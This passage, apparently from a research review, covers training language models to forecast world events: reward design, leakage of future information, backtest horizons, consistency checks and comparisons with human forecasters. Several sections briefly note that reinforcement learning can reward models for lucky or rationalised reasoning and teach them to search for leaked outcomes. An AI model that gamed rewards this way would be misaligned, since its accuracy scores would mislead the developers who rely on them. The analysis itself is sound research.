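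Turtel and colleagues had seen this drift in 2025. After ordinary GRPO, their model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, it reasoned that this was very unlikely and answered 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%. (That model had a different fault: it sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote nonsense, and the researchers had to add penalties for both.)

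Ye and colleagues tested the division by training otherwise identical models with and without it. The probabilities from models trained with it got steadily worse during training, whether the reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score. These models still picked the most likely outcome about as often, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. They became overconfident in these experiments, but with more than two outcomes the division can also make forecasts too flat or shift probability between options. Most of the recent systems avoid the problem by leaving the division out.

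### Rewards for luck and hindsight

Repeating questions can also make forecasts extreme. Each question has only one outcome, so a model trained on the same question again does best by answering 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues found that repeated passes led to severe overfitting, so they showed the model each question once, in order of date. A forecasting dataset can therefore be used for only one pass, unlike good mathematics problems, which can be reused many times. It also becomes unsuitable for newer models, because their training data may cover the events in it.

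A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sensible, especially on yes-or-no questions. Chandak and colleagues point out that bad reasoning still has about an even chance of reaching the right answer on these questions, and when it does, training reinforces it. Lee and colleagues say that it is easier in forecasting than in other kinds of RL for a model to earn rewards without learning to reason properly.

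One test record that Afifi and colleagues published shows how this can happen. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign and reasoned about what he might do if he won. The filter against future information blocked most of the pages the model tried to read. The model answered 20%. No such meeting took place, so it got an excellent Brier score of 0.04 for an analysis that was two years out of date. In training, the update would have reinforced that analysis whenever the model's other attempts at the question had given higher probabilities.

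Lucky guesses are rarer on open-ended questions, since a forecaster is unlikely to name Ukraine's next prime minister by chance. But Chandak and colleagues found that training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. They got the best overall results from mixing the two types, and added about 2,000 yes-or-no questions to their final training set.

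Xu and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for matching a single known outcome may teach it to rationalise. Suppose an outsider won a close election. Training would strengthen whatever arguments led to a high forecast for the outsider, including ones that the evidence available before the election didn't support. Over many elections, bad arguments should lead to wrong forecasts as often as right ones, but a training set may contain only a few similar cases. In their survey, the researchers describe this as a possible effect and don't measure its size.

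### Leaks from the future

All of this assumes that the model doesn't know what happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard that is to ensure. Leaked information about outcomes inflates a model's test scores and, during training, teaches the model to look for leaks.

Search engines are the most obvious risk. They let a user limit results to pages from before a certain date, but a website may have edited an old page without changing its date, and the comments or sidebar may show newer news. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo among pages dated between January and September 2024. One result, dated January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October.

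Even when every page has the right date, the order of search results can reveal later events, because the search engine's ranking reflects today's knowledge. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. A filter that checks each page for later facts can't catch this, because the page doesn't contain any. An archive with its own simple or old search program is safer, though it may find less. Ye and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues used frozen archives. Afifi and colleagues kept the live web and used three filters: a list of banned sites, a date check, and a language model that screens every result.

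The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks you whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 can appear in a dataset of resolved questions made in 2025 only if the answer is no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early, as had at least 10% in another dataset. The solution is to keep only questions that would have resolved by the time the dataset was made, whatever the answer.

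Questions written from the news have a similar weakness, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that weak programs could use such clues to answer over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

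Finally, the stated knowledge cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, but when Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It might have guessed the date, since people were already discussing the visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit. Ye and colleagues trained only on events after their model's release, and Afifi and colleagues took a similar precaution. The Qwen3 models in OpenForecaster and *Future-as-Label* came out in April 2025 without an official cutoff, so they may already have known about some of the 2024 events used to train them. OpenForecaster's test questions all came after the release. Those in *Future-as-Label* start slightly before the release, in February 2025, but the untrained model's score of 0.247 suggests that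 it remembered very few of the answers.

The surest protection is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on a daily stream of live questions and rewards it when they resolve. This rules out leaks, but training again has to wait for the answers.

### How the systems compare with skilled people

In the summer of 2024, the best human forecasters were still more accurate than language models. Lee and colleagues cite results from ForecastBench, which asks questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records, had a combined Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The best language model listed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast of the public.

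Progress was fast after that, as the forecasting company Mantic describes in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for amateurs and professionals, the scores of the five best AI entrants have risen steadily since AI systems first took part in the summer of 2024. In the autumn 2025 Cup, Mantic's system beat most of the professional forecasters and the community prediction, which combines all the human participants' forecasts.

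Mantic got that result using general models from the large AI companies and its own software for gathering information, without training any of the models to forecast. Later it trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 past questions, with the Brier score as the reward. On Metaculus's scale, where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8. This is roughly equivalent to giving the true outcome a probability of 69% each time instead of 65%. It put the model marginally ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Without Mantic's research and tools, the same kind of training added only 3 points. The trained model also made different mistakes from the others, and the best combination of five forecasts included two from it.

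A tournament win is encouraging but noisy evidence of forecasting skill. Many questions in a season may depend on the same few events, and Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who bets everything on one election winner can finish first half the time. They also warn that a system with access to human forecasts may copy them. Copying alone can't beat the crowd, but a system could start from the crowd's forecast and improve on it slightly.

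Prediction markets have been harder to beat than individual people. On Ye and colleagues' test questions from spring 2026, the crowd gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as their trained model did, down from about twice as much before training. When Afifi and colleagues gave their models the market price, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the market, and none reliably beat it. That test included Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models from Anthropic and Google, but each could make only three web searches per question, so the result may understate what the strongest systems can do. Together with the Metaculus results, these comparisons suggest that on questions resolving within weeks or a few months, the best AI forecasters are at least as good as most skilled individuals but do not reliably beat a well-informed market.

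## Why past events give little training for forecasts decades ahead

Past events can train a model to forecast weeks or months ahead, but the dates involved make this much harder for the coal question. A backtest has to begin after the model's training text ends and finish before today, so the longest horizon it can cover is

today's date − knowledge cutoff.

A developer in October 2026 whose model has a mid-2025 cutoff has only about fifteen months of events that the model hasn't read about. A ten-year backtest needs a model that has read nothing written after October 2016. Practising forecasts as long as the one about coal would require a model whose training text ends in 2011.

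A developer could keep a 2025 model until 2035 and then train it on ten-year forecasting questions, but this would only improve a model that was already ten years old.

Testing whether the training worked requires an even earlier cutoff than these dates suggest. If a developer rewards a model with a 2016 cutoff for accurate forecasts about 2026, many of the outcomes will depend on the pandemic of 2020, so the model may learn to answer as though it expected one. Its forecasts on other questions about the same decade would then improve without any gain in general skill. To check for that gain, the developer would have to test the model on a later decade, and the next one ends in 2036. To train on one ten-year period and test on the next today, the developer would need a model with a cutoff twenty years ago.

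| Forecast horizon | Latest cutoff for any backtest in 2026 | Latest cutoff if a later period of the same length is kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2025 | 2024 |
| 5 years | 2021 | 2016 |
| 10 years | 2016 | 2006 |
| 15 years | 2011 | 1996 |
| 20 years | 2006 | 1986 |

### Models that have read only old text

A current model told to ignore everything since 2016 is not a reliable substitute for a model from 2016. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave a language model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each firm's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. Telling the model not to use later information didn't eliminate the problem. Deleting names isn't a safe solution either, since the model could still identify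 the firm from 70% of the censored extracts.

Another option is to use models that companies released years ago. In *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026) had twelve OpenAI models from 2021 to 2025 rate the outlook for roughly 7,000 American stocks at a time. The ratings predicted returns to some extent, even after allowing for what market prices already implied. But even the oldest of these models allows a backtest of only about five years.

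For longer forecasts, somebody has to train a new model on old text. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*. One of his examples is a model trained on nothing written after 2019, which researchers could test on events up to 2024. He was especially interested in whether the model, given the news as it came in, could predict the next six months during the first year of the pandemic. Human forecasters often went wrong that year.

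Evans named two main obstacles, the supply of old text and the cost of training. A leading model might need 50 trillion words, and training one might cost more than $200 million. To reduce the cost, he suggested training a single model in date order and splitting off a copy at each cutoff. To get more text, he suggested having another language model paraphrase old documents, ideally one trained only on old text so that it couldn't add anything modern. He also argued that the shortage of text is less serious than it looks, because most of what is missing from earlier decades is casual writing such as Reddit posts, while the scientific papers, statistics and encyclopedias that matter most for forecasting often survive.

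In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) built a series of this kind, with a version for every month from 2013 to 2024. They trained models with up to four billion parameters on a trillion words and word fragments, sorted by date. On tests of common sense and language understanding, the models come close to ordinary open models of similar size, such as Google's Gemma-3-4B, but trail them on several tasks. Investment portfolios based on them did nearly as well as portfolios based on models whose training data included text from after the investment dates.

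In 2026, the earliest of these versions allows a horizon of about thirteen years, up from fifteen months. However, matching Gemma-3-4B is a modest standard, since these models are at most half the size of OpenForecaster, which is itself small. Thirteen years is also too short to train on one decade and test on the next.

### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on much older text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion words and word fragments of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. In principle, it allows forecasts up to 95 years ahead.

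To measure how training on old text affected Talkie's ability, its developers trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well at basic language and arithmetic but worse on average, and much of the gap was in factual knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans probably explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books were only 30% as efficient as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple clean-up of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

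Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion words and word fragments from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That is only a few percent of the 50 trillion words Evans mentioned, and getting more would require finding and scanning more texts from that period.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, a language model with a 1930 cutoff, called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it did warn of tension between China and Japan. For 2026, it predicted steamships connecting London and New York in ten days. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five, so the model was probably repeating much older text. Even a cutoff that keeps out all later text doesn't make a model reason like a well-informed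 person in 1930.

Levine and colleagues also tried to measure how well Talkie anticipates the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated the surprise of each one, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the text, divided by the text's length in bytes (a byte is about one letter). At 1 bit per byte, the model gives each letter a probability of one half on average. For a description of 100 letters, a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte means that the model gives the whole text a probability about a million times lower.

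The model's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It could have risen both because more distant events are harder to foresee and because later descriptions contain unfamiliar names and words. The name "Khrushchev" would add to the model's surprise even if it had foreseen a crisis over Cuba. Surprise may have levelled off only because, by the 1960s, the model was getting little help from anything except its general knowledge of English, so the levelling off doesn't show that the 2000s were as foreseeable as the 1960s.

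The list also contains only events that happened. To judge a forecaster, one needs the revolutions and inventions that people expected but that never came. Some later facts had also leaked into the training text, including details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks presumably lowered the surprise for the 1940s, which could make the later rise look too steep. Levine and colleagues call the test an early attempt and plan better ones. A direct test would ask Talkie for probabilities on a fixed list of questions and compare its Brier score with that of a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change.

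### Four separate periods in a century

Even if researchers solved all these problems and had a perfect model for every year since 1931, they would still have only one history to train on.

The 95 years from 1931 to 2026 contain 76 starting years for a twenty-year forecast, from 1931 to 2006, but only four twenty-year periods that don't overlap. A forecast from 1970 to 1990 and one from 1971 to 1991 cover nineteen of the same years. If a twenty-year change is the sum of twenty independent yearly changes, two such changes that start k years apart have a correlation of

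1 − k/20

for k up to 20, which is 0.95 for neighbouring years. Applying this to all 76 starting years, their average is about as uncertain as the average of 4.2 independent outcomes. Adding the overlapping periods to the four separate ones therefore gains almost nothing.

Asking many questions about the same period provides less training than the number of questions suggests, because the answers often share causes. For example, a developer could ask of every country whether its coal consumption in 2026 would be below half its 2011 level. The answers would differ, since Britain's consumption fell by far more than half while India's rose. But cheap gas, cheaper solar panels and climate policy affected many countries at once. China alone also burns over half of the world's coal, so a model could learn a lot from Britain and still be wrong about the world total.

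With the earlier correlation of 0.05 between questions from the same period, four periods provide at most as much information as 80 independent questions. That is far fewer than the roughly 340 needed to tell a forecast of 60% from a true chance of 70%, but more than the 36 needed to tell 30% from 10%. So training on past periods could plausibly correct a model that predicts too much or too little upheaval, but it could hardly teach the model to make fine distinctions between probabilities.

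Going back to 1800 would add six or seven twenty-year periods, but there is less text from those periods and their lessons are more likely to be outdated. In the nineteenth century coal was replacing wood and people had little reason to give it up, so a model trained on that century would learn that coal consumption rises.

### The questions that survive

Training also requires a list of questions, and whoever writes the list today knows what turned out to matter. Someone writing questions for a model whose training data ends in 1930 will naturally think of computers and atomic weapons, and asking about them gives the model a hint. Questions that people wrote down at the time would avoid this problem, but few of them are usable.

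Luke Muehlhauser looked for such questions for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and describes the difficulties in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others are precise but hard to check, because the statistics have changed. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but a later study found two sources for the actual number that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Hardly any of the forecasts came with probabilities. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would be at 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but it can't be given a Brier score because it has no stated probability.

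Generating questions mechanically avoids part of this bias. A program can generate a question for every statistical series that existed in 1970, about whether the figure will be higher in 1990. But only the series still published in 1990 provide answers, and these are more likely to concern things that stayed important. Sarkar and Vafa make the same point about training text. If a collection of old financial news covers only firms that survived, a model can learn from it which kinds of firm survive, even though every article is old. Evans calls this the "shadow of the future" on stored data and thinks it can't be removed entirely.

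### How well people have forecast 10 and 25 years ahead

Most historical forecasts are little help in measuring human skill, for the reasons Muehlhauser gives. He learned more from the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament of the early 2010s, most questions had horizons of one to six months, but some ran longer than a year. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did better than chance, and about as well at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser cautiously concludes that their accuracy might decline fairly slowly over longer periods.

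The best evidence on forecasts more than ten years ahead comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and all of their forecasts had resolved by 2022. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power after a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes.

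The study counts people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work. It compares them with well-educated generalists, and compares both groups with a simple rule that gives every question a probability equal to how often such events actually happened over that horizon. The rule is hard to beat because no one could have known those frequencies in advance. The table gives average Brier scores.

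| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | Simple rule | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

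The scores can't be compared directly across horizons, because the events become more common as the horizon lengthens. As Paleka and colleagues note, always forecasting the true frequency b gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which rises with b until b reaches one half. A fairer comparison is the share of the simple rule's penalty that the forecasters avoided. On nuclear weapons, specialists avoided about two thirds at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, both groups avoided about a third at 10 years and an eighth at 25. Skill declined with distance on both subjects, but the specialists on nuclear weapons kept much more of it.

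The specialists also seem to have had good reasons for their forecasts. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. In the 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Generalists gave 52% and 13%.

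This is evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but it is weaker than the number of questions suggests. Five of the 42 nuclear questions resolved yes at 25 years, and these five answers come from three countries, because both surveys asked about Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests also followed directly from India's. Yet the paper's main significance test on nuclear weapons treats 126 combinations of question and horizon as separate observations. The border questions have the same problem, since five of the nine changes followed the break-up of the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, and three others involved Ethiopia.

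Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round every probability to the nearest tenth, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. They attribute the result to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, also suggests that most of the questions were easy, but adds that the forecasters may have been unusually good too.

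We have only one history to score forecasts against, and a question about nuclear war shows how much the scores depend on it. In 1997, the specialists gave nuclear war an average probability of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. There was no war, so the specialists had the better average Brier score, at 0.01 against 0.06. If a war had broken out before 2007, the generalists would have had the better score, at 0.73 against 0.85. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether 11% was too high or the world was lucky.

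The researchers also extended their results to 100 years by fitting a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On this curve, it takes a little more than 50 years for forecasts about borders to become no better than answering 50% to every question, while forecasts about nuclear weapons stay better than that for a century. Three points are a weak basis for extrapolating that far. Answering 50% is also a very low standard for rare events, since somebody who always said 0% about nuclear weapons would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

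### What is known about models at longer horizons

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) should eventually measure how models' accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens. A program writes questions from statistical series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by 10%, and asks for forecasts 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead, and 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. Because the questions are otherwise identical, differences in accuracy between horizons will be much easier to interpret than in Tetlock's data. But for forecasts made in 2024, the three-year answers arrive in 2027 and the ten-year answers in 2034.

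ForecastBench's results so far reflect mainly short horizons. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Systems enter a preliminary ranking about 10 days after submitting their forecasts and the main ranking after 50 days. The institute last surveyed superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. The result is good evidence that models have caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions, but almost no evidence of how the two compare on forecasts ten years ahead.

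Other measurements cover even shorter periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models with prediction markets at different times before an event. Some models did better than the market early on, but the market overtook them as the event approached because prices reflected breaking news faster. Even the early forecasts weren't made years ahead, since the shortest group contains forecasts made within three hours of the result.

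Simulated worlds can let researchers test long-range forecasts without waiting years for the answers. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used an open-source strategy game in which computer players build empires. They stopped each game partway, described the situation to 28 language models, and asked them to forecast the later size of each empire's treasury, territory or population. The models gave a range of values for each answer, such as a level that they gave the result a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers scored the whole range with CRPS, a measure that works like adding up the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no question about the number, such as whether the treasury will be below 100, below 101 and so on.

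At the shortest horizon, models with better results on standard AI tests also made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of +0.67. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), so the more capable models tended to do worse, though the uncertainty is large. The more capable models extended fast growth further into the future, which raised the upper end of their ranges. When a war or a collapse ended the growth, the upper end was far too high.

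To test this explanation, the researchers gave models the start of 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially and then fell after a public-health measure. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When cases grew linearly before the same kind of reversal, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. The problem therefore seems to come from the combination of fast growth and a change of direction.

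The same reversal appeared in real data. Merrill and colleagues used weekly measles cases in the United States from 1928 to 1962. The data covered 1,339 outbreaks, separated by state and season, and they did not select for dramatic ones. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 twenty weeks ahead. It did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

More reasoning doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. Among the models that reasoned by default, the correlation at the longest horizon in the game was even more negative, at −0.56. In most of the other tests, the models were given only numbers, so naming the subject might help. Telling them which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting did remove the problem, although they may have memorized what happened there. For countries with hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6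 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, its output included the possibility that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

The most worrying result for anyone training models on past events is that yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the problem. More capable models scored better on them even at the game's longest horizon, with a correlation of +0.45. The coal question has the same limitation. Suppose two models both give a 10% chance that consumption will fall below half, but one predicts it might triple by 2040 and the other predicts it will hardly grow. They get the same Brier score whatever happens, so a reward based on that question alone would never correct the first model's exaggerated growth forecast.

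## Signals that arrive before the answer does

Past events supply too few outcomes to train a model on questions like the one about coal, so researchers have looked for stand-in signals. Developers can measure these soon and reward them in place of the late or missing answer. The candidates are consistency among a model's own forecasts, the forecasts made a year later, early measurements that usually go with the final result, and agreement with other forecasters. Good forecasts tend to score better than bad ones on each signal, but that may stop being true once a model trains on it.

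### Forecasts that contradict one another

Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that coal consumption in 2040 will be below half its 2025 level. In a separate conversation, it gives a 70% chance that consumption will be at least half. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, so we already know that at least one is wrong.

A bettor could profit from the mistake. At the model's prices, a ticket that pays $1 if coal falls below half costs 20 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 70 cents. Exactly one will pay, so buying both earns 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts for a finite set of events fit some probability distribution exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

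Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into ten checks. Their bettor trades with an automated market maker that pays according to logarithms. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability n, the bettor moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, choosing r so that the profit is the same either way. That guaranteed profit is the violation score:

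V = −2 log[√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)].

When p and n add up to 1, the square roots also add up to 1 and the score is zero. The coal pair scores 0.013, and the bettor's prices are about 25% and 75%. A pair of 1% and 89% is also ten points short of 100% but scores 0.057, because a few points change the odds much more near zero. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A model gets roughly 0.01 for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed on more than half of such pairs.

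To find out whether consistency goes with accuracy, they tested eight language models with different prompts on questions that resolved in mid-2024. They left out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% every time. The table shows how strongly violations of some of the checks correlated with the Brier score. A high number means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Coal example | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news |
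|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Below half; not below half | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than one it implies | Below half; below three quarters | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Two events together fit the chances of each | Below half, and China halves its use | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional chances multiply correctly | China halves its use; below half if so | 0.92 | 0.71 |
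| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional chances does best, perhaps because passing it requires some idea of how events depend on one another. The simplest check did badly on the news questions, where forecasters that violated it less were slightly less accurate. Part of the correlation also comes from general ability, since a better model tends to be better at both. The same forecasters' error rate on a general knowledge exam had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on the first set of questions and 0.38 on the second, not far below the combined checks. (A second way of scoring violations, which allows for random variation in a model's answers, gave stronger combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.)

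Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar pattern with different data. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. Ranking the models by this profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. But the profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. One model can therefore be far more consistent than another but forecast only slightly better.

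Consistency also varies with factors unrelated to forecasting skill. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the questions made one model significantly less consistent. Asking it about all 14 ranges at once almost eliminated its contradictions, because it could make the numbers add up as it wrote them.

### Consistent answers about 2028 and 2035

These checks are especially useful because they work however far off the answer is. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. Andrews and Sarkar asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar at each distance, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day.

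Chandak and colleagues used the 2028 questions to test OpenForecaster, their model trained on past news events. In the paper's main text, they report that training reduced violations by 44% on the betting score and 19% on the other score. Their detailed results show reductions of only 15% and 4% for what appears to be the same comparison. The smaller figures seem more reliable because they come with a breakdown by check. Violations fell by 75% on the check that combines two events, but rose by 46% on the simplest check, which pairs an event with its opposite. The average violation on that simplest check rose from 0.043 to 0.063, which is about the same as changing the answers for such a pair from 50% and 70% to 50% and 74%.

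OpenForecaster's training rewarded accuracy, not consistency, so even a modest improvement in consistency on questions about 2028 is encouraging. But it is weak evidence that the forecasts became more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who is therefore never inconsistent but nearly always wrong. A model that was wrongly certain that coal consumption would triple by 2040 could likewise pass every consistency check, as long as its other forecasts followed from that one.

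Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows how imitation can produce contradictions. Suppose half the writers in the training data say coal will fall below half and the other half say it won't. Suppose also that the first group wrote 70% of the text in an environmentalist style, and the second group wrote 70% of the text in a trade-press style. A perfect imitator then answers 70% when the question is in the first style and 30% when it is in the second. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because next-word prediction never compares the two answers. A consistency reward would compare them, but the model could settle on 30%, 70% or anything between.

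### Repairing the contradictions

If a model's forecasts contradict each other, the obvious repair is to move them to the nearest consistent ones. Suppose it gives coal a 30% chance of falling below half and a 20% chance of falling below three quarters. The second event has to happen whenever the first does, so it can't be less likely. The nearest consistent forecasts are 25% for both.

This repair always improves the total Brier score, as Dragonevskiy notes in extending an earlier theorem. The total penalty for the two questions drops from 1.13 to 1.125 if coal falls below half and both events happen, from 0.73 to 0.625 if coal ends up between half and three quarters, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if it stays above three quarters. But the guaranteed gain is only 0.005, and it applies to the total, so if 20% was the right forecast for the second question, the repair has made that forecast worse.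 *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that you can't tell from the numbers alone which forecast to trust.

They tested several repairs on forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Another model wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite or a version with a stricter threshold, and GPT-5.1 forecast those too. The table gives the changes relative to the original forecasts. The middle column covers groups of outcomes whose chances should add up to 100%, and the last column covers events that imply one another.

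| Repair | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Violations removed, outcomes adding up to 100% | Violations removed, events implying others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Ask an untrained language model to reconcile them | +4.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | 42% | 53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them | −9.3% | 86% | 83% |

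The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts left about half the contradictions and improved accuracy more than the exact mathematical repair did. Yuan and colleagues' method improved accuracy the most, but it didn't learn from consistency alone. About a third of its training penalty was the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, and another third kept it close to the original forecasts. It also read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as with the mathematical repair. Contradictions seem most useful as a sign that something is wrong, but a model still needs evidence to find out what.

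Paleka and colleagues tried to make a model's forecasts more consistent without using outcomes. They had GPT-4o-mini answer related questions and replaced its forecasts with the prices a bettor would choose, sometimes repeating the process several times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

### Next year's forecast as the target

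A forecaster who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should change it now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that China adopts a strict limit on coal during 2027. If it does, a good forecaster would then give the coal question 40%, and if it doesn't, 15%. Today's forecast should be

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%.

More generally, today's probability should equal the expected value of next year's, or p₂₀₂₆ = E[p₂₀₂₇]. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a language model's successive answers to one question.

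A developer could therefore score the 2026 forecast in 2027, instead of waiting until 2041, by penalising its squared distance from the 2027 forecast. The expected penalty is lowest when the 2026 forecast equals the expected value of the 2027 forecast, which is 20% here. The same arithmetic makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Next year's forecast is also much less noisy than the outcome. The outcome of an event with a 20% chance has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 2027 forecast, which is 40% one time in five and 15% otherwise, has a variance of 0.01. About 256 independent questions are needed to separate the average scores of a 20% forecast and a 30% forecast by two standard errors when scoring against outcomes, but only 16 when scoring against next year's forecasts. This assumes next year's forecasts are right on average.

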